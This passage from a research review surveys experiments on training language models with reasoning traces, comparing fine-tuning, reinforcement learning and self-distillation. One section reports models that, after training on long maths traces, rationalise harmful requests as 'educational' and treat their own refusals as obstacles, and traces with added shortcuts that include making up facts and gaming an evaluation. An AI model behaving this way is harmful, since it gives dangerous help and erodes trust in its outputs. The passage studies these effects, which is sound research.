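Correct but unnecessary steps had a different effect. Puduppully and colleagues trained two models on traces that computed every quantity in the problem, whether or not the question required it. On problems with 15 operations, these models scored 87% and 90%, lower than the models trained on clean traces. On problems with 23 operations, they scored 69% and 67%, compared with 58% and 47% for the two comparable clean models. The extra steps may have helped by giving the models practice with longer traces.

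These models also bear on an earlier claim that models trained on iGSM plan ahead. iGSM's creators inferred this from the fact that their models computed only what the question required. Training on the longer traces largely removed that habit, with only 40% of traces free of unnecessary steps at 15 operations, against 99.9% after clean training. Puduppully and colleagues also gave the clean model familiar texts with a different question at the end. In problems generated with 20 operations, the share of correct answers with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and nearly all the extra steps led towards the original question. So the training data clearly shaped the habit. Still, more than 96% of the correct solutions had no unnecessary steps, which is hard to explain if the model had learned nothing about selecting necessary steps.

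### Correct answers after invalid steps

Clean training did not guarantee valid traces on harder problems. Among the clean model's correct answers, the share with an invalid trace was 0.5% at 15 operations, 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% at 23. At 23 operations, about half of these invalid traces had visible faults, such as a symbol the model had never defined. The others had mistakes that could be found only by comparing the trace with the problem. None had an arithmetic error as its first fault.

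Most of the answers were correct by luck. In 377 of the 750 invalid traces at this level, a step used the wrong inputs. In 234 of these, the wrong inputs gave the same value as the right ones, and in another 119 the model later multiplied the wrong value by zero. Such coincidences are common when numbers can take only 23 values and are often zero. In ordinary arithmetic, more of these mistakes would probably have led to wrong answers.

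A valid trace also remained good evidence of a correct answer. Based on counts from Puduppully and colleagues, 94% of valid traces at 23 operations ended in the correct answer, compared with 32% of invalid ones. A correct answer was much weaker evidence of a valid trace.

### Swapped traces in mazes

Swapped traces had a very different effect in mazes. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained networks of about 380 million parameters from scratch to write a path through a 30 by 30 grid. The traces were logs of A\*, a search algorithm that at each step explores the cell with the lowest sum of the distance travelled so far and the estimated distance to the goal. A checker replays each log and rejects it if any entry breaks the algorithm's rules, for example by entering a wall.

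The models trained on 500,000 mazes of one type, and the tests included other types. The table gives the percentage of correct paths.

| Training mazes | Test mazes | Path only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridors without loops | Same type | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| Corridors without loops | Caves | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 |
| Random walls | Same type | – | 56.2 | 89.1 |
| Random walls | Caves | – | 62.1 | 95.4 |

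The models trained on swapped traces never produced a valid trace, but they did far better than the model trained on paths alone, and often better than the models trained on correct traces. For the mazes with random walls, Valmeekam and colleagues still found an advantage over correct traces when they repeated the training from a different starting point. In a smaller experiment where they swapped only some of the traces, accuracy fell as they swapped more, then rose again as nearly all the traces became irrelevant. They conclude that consistency matters more than meaning. Mixtures may have done worst because a model trained on one has no way to predict whether the trace it is writing will be useful.

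Swapped traces must supply something that paths alone do not. They may teach the network how the grid works, since a log from another maze still shows which cells are neighbours and how distances add up. These networks had no such knowledge before training. Alternatively, the traces may allow extra computation, because a log can run to thousands of tokens. Training on meaningless filler of the same length would help to distinguish these explanations.

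Neither benefit appeared in iGSM. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that this is because the unfamiliar mazes have a new layout in a grid of the same size, whereas harder word problems require a longer chain of calculations. The form of the answer may also matter. A maze path is a series of steps, and the model can work out each move after writing the previous one. The answer in iGSM is a single number, so without a useful trace the model has to do the whole calculation before writing it.

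Longer searches were difficult even for a model trained on correct traces. Valmeekam and colleagues trained a model on search logs of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens, and it solved 68% of new mazes in that range. On mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, it solved 16%, and only about half of its correct paths followed a valid trace.

Reinforcement learning then improved the models' answers but not their traces. The model trained on correct logs of mazes with random walls improved from 56% to 89% accuracy on the same type of maze, but the share of its correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81% to 43%. The model trained on swapped logs improved from 89% to 98.5%, and its traces remained invalid.

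### Why an invalid trace does not rule out reasoning

Several of the same researchers argue in *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) that people should stop treating such text as a model's thoughts. A person who writes "aha" may have had a sudden insight, but when a model writes it, the only certain change is one more token in its context. They object to the assumption that a user can read the trace as an explanation of the answer, but not to research on how the text helps the model. Valmeekam and colleagues accept that a trace can sometimes have a meaning people can interpret.

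A network may work out the answer soundly even when its trace is invalid, because it also computes in its internal layers before writing each token. The iGSM model without traces solved every test problem with up to four operations this way. When the swapped model solves such a problem after writing about canned peas, it must also have calculated the answer from the problem, without writing out the calculation.

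Sometimes an invalid trace contains a sign of the hidden calculation. In one case, the clean iGSM model needed to multiply by a quantity it had never defined, whose correct value was 0. It wrote the symbol q, which stood for 13, but used 0 in the multiplication. Zeros are so common in iGSM that this may have been luck, and the checker would reject the trace either way.

### From small models to pretrained ones

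Small models trained from scratch are useful because researchers know everything in their training data. Experiments on them can show that a trace may help without being valid, and that a model trained on valid traces may still produce invalid ones on longer problems. But researchers can't infer from these experiments how common either result is in large pretrained models, which may already have learned much of what the traces would teach.

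The maze experiment came out differently when Valmeekam and colleagues repeated it with a pretrained model, Qwen3-8B, and 50,000 loop-free mazes. These are the percentages of correct paths:

| Test mazes | Path only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same type as in training | 99.7 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| Long corridors | 78.2 | 99.3 | 76.6 |
| Caves | 61.5 | 53.4 | 38.1 |

Valmeekam and colleagues consider this largely consistent with their earlier results, because the model solved only 1.3% of the first type before fine-tuning. But training on paths alone was enough for that improvement, and swapped traces made all three results worse, whether slightly or by a lot. Correct traces helped greatly with long corridors but did some harm in caves. The large benefit of swapped traces may therefore occur only in networks that learn about grids from scratch.

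Pretraining also seems to make the damage from bad traces easier to undo. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) fine-tuned a pretrained 1-billion-parameter model on grade-school problems. They put realistic errors into the traces, such as multiplying instead of dividing, and carried each error through the later steps. Accuracy, counting a problem as solved if either of two attempts was right, was 43.6% after training on correct examples and 13.8% after training only on corrupted ones. Correct traces followed by wrong answers did the most harm, and wrong traces followed by correct answers did the least.

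Reinforcement learning on correct problems then brought all these models to about 60%, whatever traces they had started from. A model with no prior fine-tuning reached only 35%. Misra and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly teaches the form of a solution, while the reasoning develops during reinforcement learning. In support, they report that a model first trained on eight short examples of false sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26, later reached 69.3%, compared with 60.9% for eight examples with correct sums. False sums are unlikely to teach a model more than correct ones, so this difference probably reflects chance, and the comparison with full traces needs some caution too.

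The conclusion is plausible for a model that was pretrained on a lot of arithmetic and needed to learn how to set it out. The iGSM models had no earlier training, and training them on swapped traces, which had the right form, worked no better than training them without traces.

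## Training on long worked solutions: what carries over to other subjects and to safety

If fine-tuning on worked solutions mainly teaches a pretrained model how to set out an answer, it should do little for subjects missing from the training data. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), an influential comparison, seems to support this. The researchers trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and by reinforcement learning (RL), then changed the rules of its tasks.

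### Changing the rules after training

One task is a card game in which the model must combine the numbers on four cards to make 24. In training, jacks, queens and kings all count as 10. In the test they count as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt includes the rule each time. In the other task, the model follows directions through city streets. It chooses compass directions such as "north" in training and turns such as "slightly left" in the test. The table gives the percentage of card games solved and of correct navigation steps under the new rules.

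| Task | Before | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

Under both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, "a jack is worth 10" and "a jack is worth whatever the prompt states" gave the same answers throughout training, so this ambiguity alone cannot explain why only fine-tuning did harm. Fine-tuning probably did harm partly because it directly raises the probability of words like "north". A score of 1.3% suggests that the model kept writing compass directions where the new rules did not allow them. Reinforcement learning strengthens outputs the model already produces, so it may have preserved the model's tendency to read the rule in the prompt.

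The experiment supports a weaker claim than the paper's title suggests. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the card game by only about three points, and it started from a fine-tuned model because it needed a stable output format. The fine-tuning examples also contained no long reasoning traces, as Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*. A model trained on long traces might learn something that transfers better than the wording of one rule.

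### Why short runs mislead

Ren and colleagues tested this on models that had been through pretraining but not instruction tuning, mainly the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3. Their training set has 20,480 mathematical problems with solutions from a 32-billion-parameter model. Each solution consists of a long trace, with false starts and checks, followed by a tidy step-by-step write-up. They kept only solutions with correct answers and went through the data eight times, making 80 updates to the model on each pass. These are average scores in per cent over three runs:

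| Updates | Competition maths | Coding | Graduate science | Following instructions | Tokens per science answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.7 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 24.3 | 15.5 | 29.3 | 35.6 | 23,300 |
| 80 (one pass) | 48.3 | 42.0 | 46.1 | 58.2 | 17,000 |
| 160 | 55.3 | 48.2 | 51.7 | 61.7 | 14,100 |
| 640 (eight passes) | 66.0 | 54.5 | 63.4 | 68.4 | 9,000 |

Coding, science and instruction following all got much worse before they got better. Part of the drop may be due to the 32,768-token limit on responses. The average response was 23,300 tokens long (last column), so many attempts probably ran out of room before reaching an answer.

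Longer training on mathematics reversed the conclusion suggested by a single pass, that such training helps other reasoning only slightly and harms instruction following. Ren and colleagues reproduced this earlier finding with a separate one-pass run. With a fifth of the usual learning rate, the results were worse still, at 34.4% on coding and 40.5% on instruction following.

Repetition also helped, which is surprising if models mostly memorise during fine-tuning. With 640 updates of 32 examples each, a model trained for eight passes over about 2,500 problems scored 59.9% on science, compared with 46.8% for one trained for a single pass over all 20,000. But when Ren and colleagues doubled the learning rate, kept it constant and made 16 passes, the coding score reached 51.3% after four passes and then fell to 30.9%.

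One geometry problem shows how, between the dip and the recovery, the model learns to act on difficulties as well as write about them. After 40 updates, it derives a quartic equation it cannot solve, writes several times that it is stuck, and runs out of tokens before answering, without ever going back to a simpler approach. After 640 updates, it makes an arithmetic error partway through, but then solves the problem by an independent method, compares the two results, and returns to correct the faulty step. It checks the solution again before answering correctly.

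The result from a single problem could be due to chance, so Ren and colleagues also counted phrases that signal backtracking, such as "wait" and "try again". In science traces after 40 updates, these appeared 26 times per 1,000 tokens when the answer was wrong and 15 times when it was right. After 640 updates, the figures were 10 and 9. The model was using such phrases less and getting more answers right. But the coding traces showed no such gap at 40 updates, and counting phrases doesn't show whether the model checked its work or only wrote "let me check".

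### The same problems with and without the long trace

To isolate the effect of the long traces, Ren and colleagues deleted them and kept the finished solutions. Both versions contain worked steps, so the comparison measures what the exploration in the traces adds to a finished solution, not what steps add to a bare answer. The table shows accuracy in per cent for four sizes of Qwen3.

| Parameters (billions) | Maths, untrained | Maths, write-up only | Maths, with long trace | Science, untrained | Science, write-up only | Science, with long trace |
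|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.0 | 14.3 | 27.1 | 9.4 |
| 4 | 11.0 | 11.7 | 30.7 | 14.6 | 38.2 | 37.9 |
| 8 | 12.0 | 13.3 | 47.7 | 37.5 | 45.1 | 48.5 |
| 14 | 14.7 | 17.0 | 66.0 | 41.8 | 48.3 | 63.3 |

In competition mathematics, write-ups alone barely helped models of any size, while long traces helped every model except the smallest. Transfer to science depended much more on model size. Long traces raised the largest model's science score by 15 points, made little difference for the middle two, and lowered the smallest model's score by almost 18 points. On coding, the largest model scored 55.1% with long traces and 40.3% with write-ups alone.

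The smallest model averaged 28,200 tokens per science answer. On one number theory problem, it found the right candidates early, then wrote "Let me check 17, 53, 71" dozens of times until it ran out of tokens. This model had mostly learned to imitate long traces. Ren and colleagues also compared how well the largest and smallest models predicted 11 of the training traces. The largest model's advantage was mostly on words such as "therefore", "alternatively" and "wait", where a trace changes direction. The small model seems to have learned how to do individual calculations better than it learned when to reconsider them.

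This comparison does not separate the effect of better reasoning from the effect of more computation. After training on long traces, the largest model wrote about 9,000 tokens per science answer, compared with 1,700 after training on write-ups. The long traces also contained far more text to learn from. The smallest model's results show that writing more is not enough alone, but a larger model may need the extra length to use what it has learned.

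### Backtracking learned from an arithmetic game

Mathematical knowledge cannot account for all of the transfer. Ren and colleagues also trained models on 20,000 long traces from Countdown, the number game that Gandhi and colleagues had used to study habits of thought. These traces contain no geometry, algebra or science. In each one, the solver tries a combination of numbers, sees that it misses the target, and goes back to try another.

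After this training on a single game, the largest Qwen3 model's score on competition mathematics rose from 14.7% to 41.7%, compared with the 17.0% it reached with write-ups of real mathematical problems. Its science score rose from 41.8% to 53.0% and its coding score from 37.5% to 43.8%, so in this case habits learned from the game carried over to quite different problems.

InternLM2.5 gained little from training on Countdown solutions, going from 1.7% to only 2.3% on the competition problems. It has 20 billion parameters but was much weaker at mathematics to begin with. Ren and colleagues suggest that a search procedure is useful only to a model with enough knowledge to search through. Qwen3 may also have already seen long traces in pretraining, and the game may have brought out an existing behaviour. The experiment cannot show how much the model learned from the game, because it had no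 comparison group trained on Countdown solutions without the search.

Transfer also works from coding to mathematics. Training on 20,480 coding traces raised the competition mathematics score to 60.3%, not far below the 66.0% from training on mathematical traces.

### Bad solutions and the comparison with reinforcement learning

Poor training data can make fine-tuning look much worse than it is. Ren and colleagues used the same mathematical problems with human-written solutions from NuminaMath, a public collection. These solutions are short and often skip steps. They should be compared with the write-ups, which also lack long traces.

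| Training data for the 14-billion-parameter model | Coding (%) | Science (%) | Following instructions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 |
| NuminaMath solutions | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Write-ups with checked answers | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |

Ren and colleagues attribute the difference to quality, but the solutions also came from different sources. A Qwen model may learn more easily from text that another Qwen model wrote.

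The choice of data also affects the comparison with reinforcement learning. Using the same problems and number of updates, Ren and colleagues got 63.3% on science from fine-tuning on long traces and at most 51.2% from reinforcement learning. They do not conclude that fine-tuning is better in general. The fine-tuned model was trained on a larger model's traces, and the two methods used different amounts of computation.

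*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) compares fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on more similar amounts of data. Fine-tuning generalised much better when it used as many correct solutions as reinforcement learning did, and it matched reinforcement learning when the total number of attempts was the same. Adding a careful mix of data sources put fine-tuning ahead. For models that handle images, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also attributes the gap to training data and filters the data to narrow it. Chu and colleagues' result is therefore better evidence about fine-tuning on narrow examples than about fine-tuning as a method.

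### Harmless problems and weaker refusals

The ability to keep trying also carries over to harmful tasks. Ren and colleagues gave their models 300 harmful requests and had GPT-4.1 score each response from 1 to 5, counting only a 5, full compliance, as harmful. The largest Qwen3 model fully complied with 20.0% of the requests before training, 23.3% after training on write-ups and 53.7% after training on long traces. Both training sets used the same mathematical problems and final solutions, which were unrelated to the requests.

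Before training, the model often refused briefly. After training on long traces, it tended to begin with warnings, then describe the request as "for educational purposes", and finally give harmful details with caveats. Ren and colleagues found this kind of rationalisation in 6.3% of responses before training, 31.0% after training on write-ups and 67.3% after training on long traces. Their detector flags traces with more than two telltale phrases, so longer traces can trigger it more easily. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to work around obstacles and came to treat its own refusal as an obstacle.

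On a test of common misconceptions, which measures accuracy rather than honesty, the share of true answers rose from 80.1% to 98.2%. Training on the write-ups alone raised it to 96.3%, so the long traces contributed little to the gain.

In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned eight models that had already been post-trained, using grade-school math problems with short worked steps. As a control, they kept the stories but replaced each mathematical question with one the model could answer by copying from the story. For a story about Natalia selling clips, the new question is what she sold.

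They also had GPT-4o-mini edit longer traces to add or remove mental shortcuts, such as justifying a first answer without checking it or following only part of an instruction. The edits were meant to leave the answers correct. The table shows the change in harmful responses in percentage points, here counting any score of 3 or more as harmful.

| Model | Copying | Short worked steps | Longer traces, shortcuts removed | Longer traces, shortcuts added |
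|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | −4.8 | +0.3 | +1.0 | +0.3 |
| Phi3.5-Mini | −0.6 | +5.8 | −6.8 | +21.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | −2.2 | +8.7 | −5.7 | +22.2 |
| Mistral-7B | +7.2 | +11.3 | +0.3 | +7.7 |
| OLMoE-7x1B | −4.4 | −0.4 | −0.7 | +4.6 |
| Phi3.5-MoE | −5.3 | 0.0 | −0.7 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | −3.7 | −0.1 | −2.1 | +21.1 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | +13.3 | +16.6 | +29.2 | +36.0 |

Five of the eight models became safer after training on longer traces without shortcuts, so longer traces do not always weaken refusals. Seven of the eight were more harmful after training on traces with shortcuts added than on traces with shortcuts removed. However, the shortcuts included making up facts and gaming an evaluation, so these traces may have taught something closer to cheating than to careless arithmetic.

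### Neurons that serve both refusal and calculation

Yan and colleagues looked for the cause inside the models. They paired each harmful request with a version that states a criminal purpose, which models refuse more often, and selected the neurons whose activity rose most when the purpose was stated. Setting these neurons to zero raised harmful responses by 13.3 percentage points on average and lowered mathematical accuracy by 18.2. Doing the same to random neurons lowered harmful responses by 2.2 points and accuracy by 7.3. If refusal and calculation share neurons, changing those neurons to improve calculation could weaken refusal.

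To follow this during training, Yan and colleagues combined two changes in the neurons' activity. If a is the fall in activity on harmful requests and b is the rise on mathematical problems, their measure is

2ab / (a + b).

The harmonic mean of the two changes, a and b, is high only when both are large. For example, it is 0.16 when a = 0.4 and b = 0.1, but 0.25 when both are 0.25. For the selected neurons, its correlation with the change in harmful responses averaged 0.65 across four models, compared with 0.06 for random neurons.

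The zeroing experiment is good evidence that the two abilities overlap, but there is weaker evidence that training causes the damage through this overlap. The correlation ranged from 0.30 to 0.89 across models, and it averaged 0.54 when only the rise in mathematical activity was used. The selected neurons may also be responding to a stated criminal purpose rather than producing the refusal.

### Traces or fine-tuning in general

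Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the training data contains no reasoning steps. Training on the copying task made both Mistral-7B and Mixtral more harmful. Qwen3-4B became 12.2 points more harmful after training on arithmetic problems without worked steps, a larger increase than after training with them.

Training on reasoning still seems to add to the loss. In all eight models, the effect of training on worked steps was 3 to 11 points worse than that of training on copying. Ren and colleagues' comparison is more closely matched because it keeps the problems and final solutions fixed, and the long traces added 30 points to the loss. They say this shows that the procedures in the traces cause the loss, but the long traces also contain many more tokens, which may have changed the model more.

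Some of the loss may also come from writing a trace at test time. Qwen3 models let users turn reasoning on or off without changing parameters. Yan and colleagues found that turning it on raised the rate of harmful responses from 7.6% to 23.1% in the 32-billion-parameter model, and raised it in the other three models they tested. With reasoning off, the prompt contains an empty space where the trace would go. Some attention heads (the parts of a network that select which earlier tokens to use) focus on this space, and disabling them weakened the internal signs of refusal. Fine-tuning on mathematics left this pattern almost unchanged.

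A model trained on long traces will usually write one before responding to a harmful request, while a model trained on write-ups will usually answer more directly. The 30-point gap therefore combines what the model learned with the effect of reasoning before it responds. Making the model trained on long traces answer harmful requests directly would help separate the two effects. If it then refused as often as it did before training, the training would not have weakened its refusals, and the danger would come from the reasoning it does first.

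## Teaching with a solution the student never sees

Fine-tuning on long traces teaches a model to reproduce reasoning from another source, including habits that can do harm on other tasks. On-policy self-distillation uses worked solutions without training the student to reproduce them. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) introduced the method for mathematical reasoning in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*. They compare it to getting a problem wrong and then studying the solution to see where the reasoning failed.

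### One model as teacher and student

Suppose the problem is to find the derivative of f(x) = 3x² + 2x − 5 at x = 2. The student's prompt contains only the problem. The teacher is a frozen copy of the same model, and its prompt adds a reference solution (f′(x) = 6x + 2, so f′(2) = 14) and a request to solve the problem in its own way. The student generates an attempt with tokens y₁, …, y_N. The teacher generates no text and only assigns next-token probabilities along that attempt. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

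If x is the problem, x\* is the solution, and p_T and p_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities, the loss for one attempt is

L = (1/N) Σₙ D( p_T(· | x, x\*, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁) ‖ p_S(· | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁) ).

D is a divergence between the teacher's and student's distributions over the next token, usually Σᵥ p_T(v) ln(p_T(v)/p_S(v)), summed over all possible tokens v. Suppose the student has written "f′(2) = 6(2) + 2 =" and gives 14 a probability of 60% and 16 a probability of 40%, while the teacher gives them 95% and 5%. The divergence at this position is 0.33. If training moves the student to 90% and 10%, the divergence falls to 0.02. Zhao and colleagues also cap how much each possible token can add to the loss, because stylistic words would otherwise contribute more to it than mathematical ones.

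Outcome-only reinforcement learning teaches nothing when all attempts at a problem get the same score. When Zhao and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that way, more than half of the batches soon provided no signal. Self-distillation produced higher scores after the same number of updates, even though it limited attempts to 1,024 tokens while reinforcement learning allowed up to 16,000.

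This applies Vapnik's setting to a language model, with the solution as the privileged information. Vapnik's methods have to learn what the teacher's comments mean, whereas a language model can already read a solution. But the solution may not meet Vapnik's conditions for faster learning.

The teacher usually has another advantage besides access to the solution. In Zhao and colleagues' set-up, the teacher scores the student's text with Qwen3's reasoning mode on, while the student writes with it off. The student may therefore improve because the teacher had the solution or because the teacher was in the better mode.

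### Six versions of the same solution

Zhang and colleagues separated these two advantages by training some students with a teacher in reasoning mode but without a solution. The other students' teachers read one of the six answer-matched versions of each solution, which cover 5,319 problems. For 6 × (5 − 2) + 4, the gist is to apply the order of operations, and the polished solution sets out the three calculations. The full trace begins "Okay, let's see" and includes a check before the final answer, 22.

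They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 1,536 of the problems and tested it on 384 others with reasoning on. It solved 80.2% of these before training, and 100 updates produced these gains:

| What the teacher read besides the problem | Average length (tokens) | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1.8 |
| The answer to another problem | 13 | 1.7 |
| Answer only | 13 | 2.4 |
| Gist | 76 | 2.2 |
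| Key points | 284 | 2.8 |
| Polished solution | 526 | 3.1 |
| Summary | 841 | 2.5 |
| Full trace | 4,916 | 2.4 |

When the teacher has no solution, the student still makes more than half of even the largest gain. Giving the teacher the polished solution adds 1.3 points, averaged over three training runs. In a comparison of all six versions with one run each, this advantage had a p-value of 0.024, but correcting for six comparisons raises that to 0.15, so the difference could be due to chance. Giving the teacher full traces added only 0.6 points. On outside competition problems, the student scored 1.8 points lower with full traces than with no solution, although this difference isn't significant after correction either.

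The content of a solution still seems to matter a little. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the polished solution with one for a different problem, accuracy fell by about two points, to roughly the level reached without any solution. The same happened when they replaced the key points in this way.

Full traces helped another model, SmolLM3-3B, more. After 50 updates, students whose teacher read the full trace scored 2.6 points above the untrained model, while those whose teacher read only the problem scored 0.6 points above it. This two-point advantage appeared in all three training runs. After 100 updates, both groups scored below the untrained model, by 2.2 points with the full trace and 5.3 points without it.

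### How the student's attempts change the result

The same teacher and solutions can also make a student worse. In the experiments above, students wrote short attempts during training, with reasoning off. Zhang and colleagues then had them write long attempts with reasoning on. The figures below are the percentages of problems solved after 50 updates, again tested with reasoning on. The Qwen3 figures are averages over three kinds of solution, and the SmolLM3 figures are for full traces.

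| Model | Before training | Trained on short attempts | Trained on long attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 80.2 | 83.6 | 76.0 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 82.2 | 84.8 | 78.0 |

To look for a reason, they compared the teacher's scores for right and wrong attempts. An attempt's score was the average of ln p_T − ln p_S over its tokens, which is positive if the teacher gives the attempt a higher probability than the student does. When the teacher had the full trace, right attempts scored higher on average than wrong ones among short attempts, but lower among long ones. Training towards such a teacher could plausibly do harm.

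However, the experiment changed several things at once. The loss covered only the first 1,024 tokens, which was all of a short attempt but only the start of a long one. Spreading the loss over more of the attempt brought no clear gain at any matched point in training. Teachers also made words such as "wait" and "check" less likely, but they did so with short attempts too, and removing the pressure against these words in short-attempt training hardly changed how often students used them.

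### Following a solution from teacher to student

In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal ask where the benefit of a solution gets lost. They test four stages in Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters:

- source, whether the teacher can use the solution;
- encoding, whether its token probabilities become useful targets;
- transmission, whether the student learns from these targets; and
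- expression, whether the student applies what it learned when it writes alone.

The source is strong. These are the teacher's success rates in per cent on problems that the model had failed 12 times out of 12, and on attempts that Qiu and Agarwal cut off just after a mistake:

| Task for the teacher | Solution provided | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve a hard problem | No | 2.9 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
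| Solve a hard problem | Yes | 40.5 | 64.2 | 58.6 |
| Recover from a mistake | No | 48.5 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| Recover from a mistake | Yes | 74.5 | 88.5 | 88.5 |

Showing the teacher solutions to other problems gave almost no advantage, so the teacher was using the relevant content. Some of the improvement was copying, though. On the hard problems, a third of the improved answers closely reproduced the solution, and fewer than half gave a self-contained derivation.

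Teachers were much worse at recognising mistakes. Given the solution and an attempt that had already gone wrong, they flagged the error only 13.0% to 25.5% of the time. A teacher can evidently get back to correct reasoning without identifying where the student went wrong, for instance by using the solution to solve the problem again. Teachers gave their verdicts in words in this test, and their token probabilities could in principle contain information that the verdicts do not.

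The encoding tests therefore measured the probabilities directly. The solution changed them in every setting, but the teacher mostly disagreed with the student about as much on right attempts as on wrong ones. Qiu and Agarwal also had the student write four short continuations from a point just before a mistake, then compared the one to which the student gave the highest probability with the one whose probability the solution raised most. Choosing the second instead of the first raised the success rate from 57.4% to 63.1% in the smallest model, but made no reliable difference in the other two (73.7% to 74.3%, and 80.5% to 79.3%).

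For expression, students trained on verified corrections of mistakes became better at predicting the corrections, but no better than students trained with ordinary self-distillation at recovering from mistakes in their own writing. This was a small pilot with 20 to 25 test questions, and the untrained models already got 86% to 92% of them right, which left little room to improve.

### Reasoning arbitrage

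The most surprising result came from the transmission tests, in which Qiu and Agarwal kept the teacher's reasoning on and the student's off, and varied only whether the teacher had the solution. After 100 updates, students tested with reasoning off did better if their teacher had been given only the problem. The advantage was 15.2 points at 4 billion parameters, 8.6 at 8 billion, and 1.4 at 1.7 billion, where it could be chance. When students were tested with reasoning on, the differences were small and did not consistently favour either teacher.

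Qiu and Agarwal call this pattern reasoning arbitrage, after the financial practice of profiting from a price difference between two markets. The same model is much better at mathematics with reasoning on than with it off, and distillation transfers part of that ability to the reasoning-off mode, so the student improves without learning anything from a worked solution.

Teaching with a hidden solution transfers only part of the ability. Qiu and Agarwal trained students for about 16 passes over problems that the model had failed in all 16 attempts with reasoning off. The students then solved 3% to 7% of these problems with reasoning off and 62% to 78% with it on. But the problem sets were small, so training lasted only 6 to 30 updates.

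Zhang and colleagues' results suggest one way that seeing a solution can make a teacher less effective. With reasoning off, SmolLM3's answers grew from 833 tokens to 5,760 after 50 updates with a teacher that saw only the problem, but to only 1,809 with a teacher that read full traces. The students with longer answers were 10.6 points more accurate by then. Qwen3 showed a similar advantage for problem-only teachers after 100 updates, but it reversed when Zhang and colleagues graded only the first 4,096 tokens of each answer. Part of the arbitrage may therefore be learning to reason at length even with reasoning mode off, which a teacher with a finished solution encourages less.

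Another possibility is that the solution barely changes what the teacher teaches. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, scored an attempt by Qwen3-8B with and without the solution and got very similar probabilities for the likeliest tokens. Shrestha and Tessier (2026), in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, reached a different figure by splitting the teacher's signal into two parts:

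ln p_T − ln p_S = (ln p_T − ln p_N) + (ln p_N − ln p_S),

where p_N is the probability from a teacher in the same mode without the solution. The first bracket is the solution's contribution, and the second is what the student could learn without it. For the same model and a set of mathematical problems, the solution's contribution made up 46% of the signal at the start of training. The two findings may be compatible, because this calculation counts changes to very unlikely tokens as heavily as changes to likely ones. In any case, adding the solution brought no consistent improvement in accuracy at this size.

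### When teacher and student use the same mode

Arbitrage is impossible if both copies use the same mode, so any gain must come from the text that the teacher reads.

In Qiu and Agarwal's experiments with reasoning on for both teacher and student, standard self-distillation left the students 1.9 to 3.6 points below the untrained models after 100 updates. A variant called Purified OPSD left them 0.7 to 1.9 points above. It discounts the part of the teacher's signal that comes from the solution alone and keeps the targets close to the original model's predictions. OLMo, from another model family, scored 55.8% before training, 52.4% after training on the ordinary targets and 58.5% after training on the purified ones. Self-distillation with solutions can therefore help a student if some of the solutions' influence is filtered out of the targets.

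However, a gain that depends on the teacher having a solution does not necessarily depend on what that solution contains. Shrestha and Tessier trained Qwen3-8B with reasoning off for both the teacher and student copies, and gave some teachers the solution to a different problem. The table shows average accuracy in per cent on four mathematics benchmarks, with reasoning off.

| Teacher's mode | Solution the teacher read | Accuracy |
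|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 35.6 |
| Reasoning off | Correct | 59.5 |
| Reasoning off | From another problem | 67.6 |
| Reasoning on | Correct | 59.4 |
| Reasoning on | None | 60.3 |

Giving the teacher a solution to a different problem produced a gain of 32 points, 8 more than giving it the correct solution. The teacher can't have been passing on the solution in that case, because it never saw it. Perhaps any worked solution in the prompt makes the teacher favour a more careful style, and the correct one helps less because it may also pull the teacher towards one particular path.

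The pattern does not always hold. With the teacher's reasoning on, the right solution did help the 4-billion-parameter model on all three competition benchmarks and the smallest model on two of them. After training on science questions, though, the smallest model did better on all three science benchmarks when its teacher had no solution. Shrestha and Tessier trained each version only once, so some of these reversals may be noise.

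### New problems and other subjects

Self-distillation can also look better than it is if the test reuses the training problems. Adhinarta and colleagues re-examined a related method, self-distillation policy optimisation, in which the teacher is given a successful attempt by the student and any error messages. Its developers had reported a 7.6% advantage over reinforcement learning in coding, but they had trained on every problem using half of its test cases, then evaluated on the same problems using all of them.

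Adhinarta and colleagues kept half of the problems out of training. After 200 updates, Qwen3-8B had gained 18.4 points on new test cases for the training problems but lost 2.5 points on new problems. With reinforcement learning, it gained 3.7 points on the new problems. Two other models showed the same contrast.

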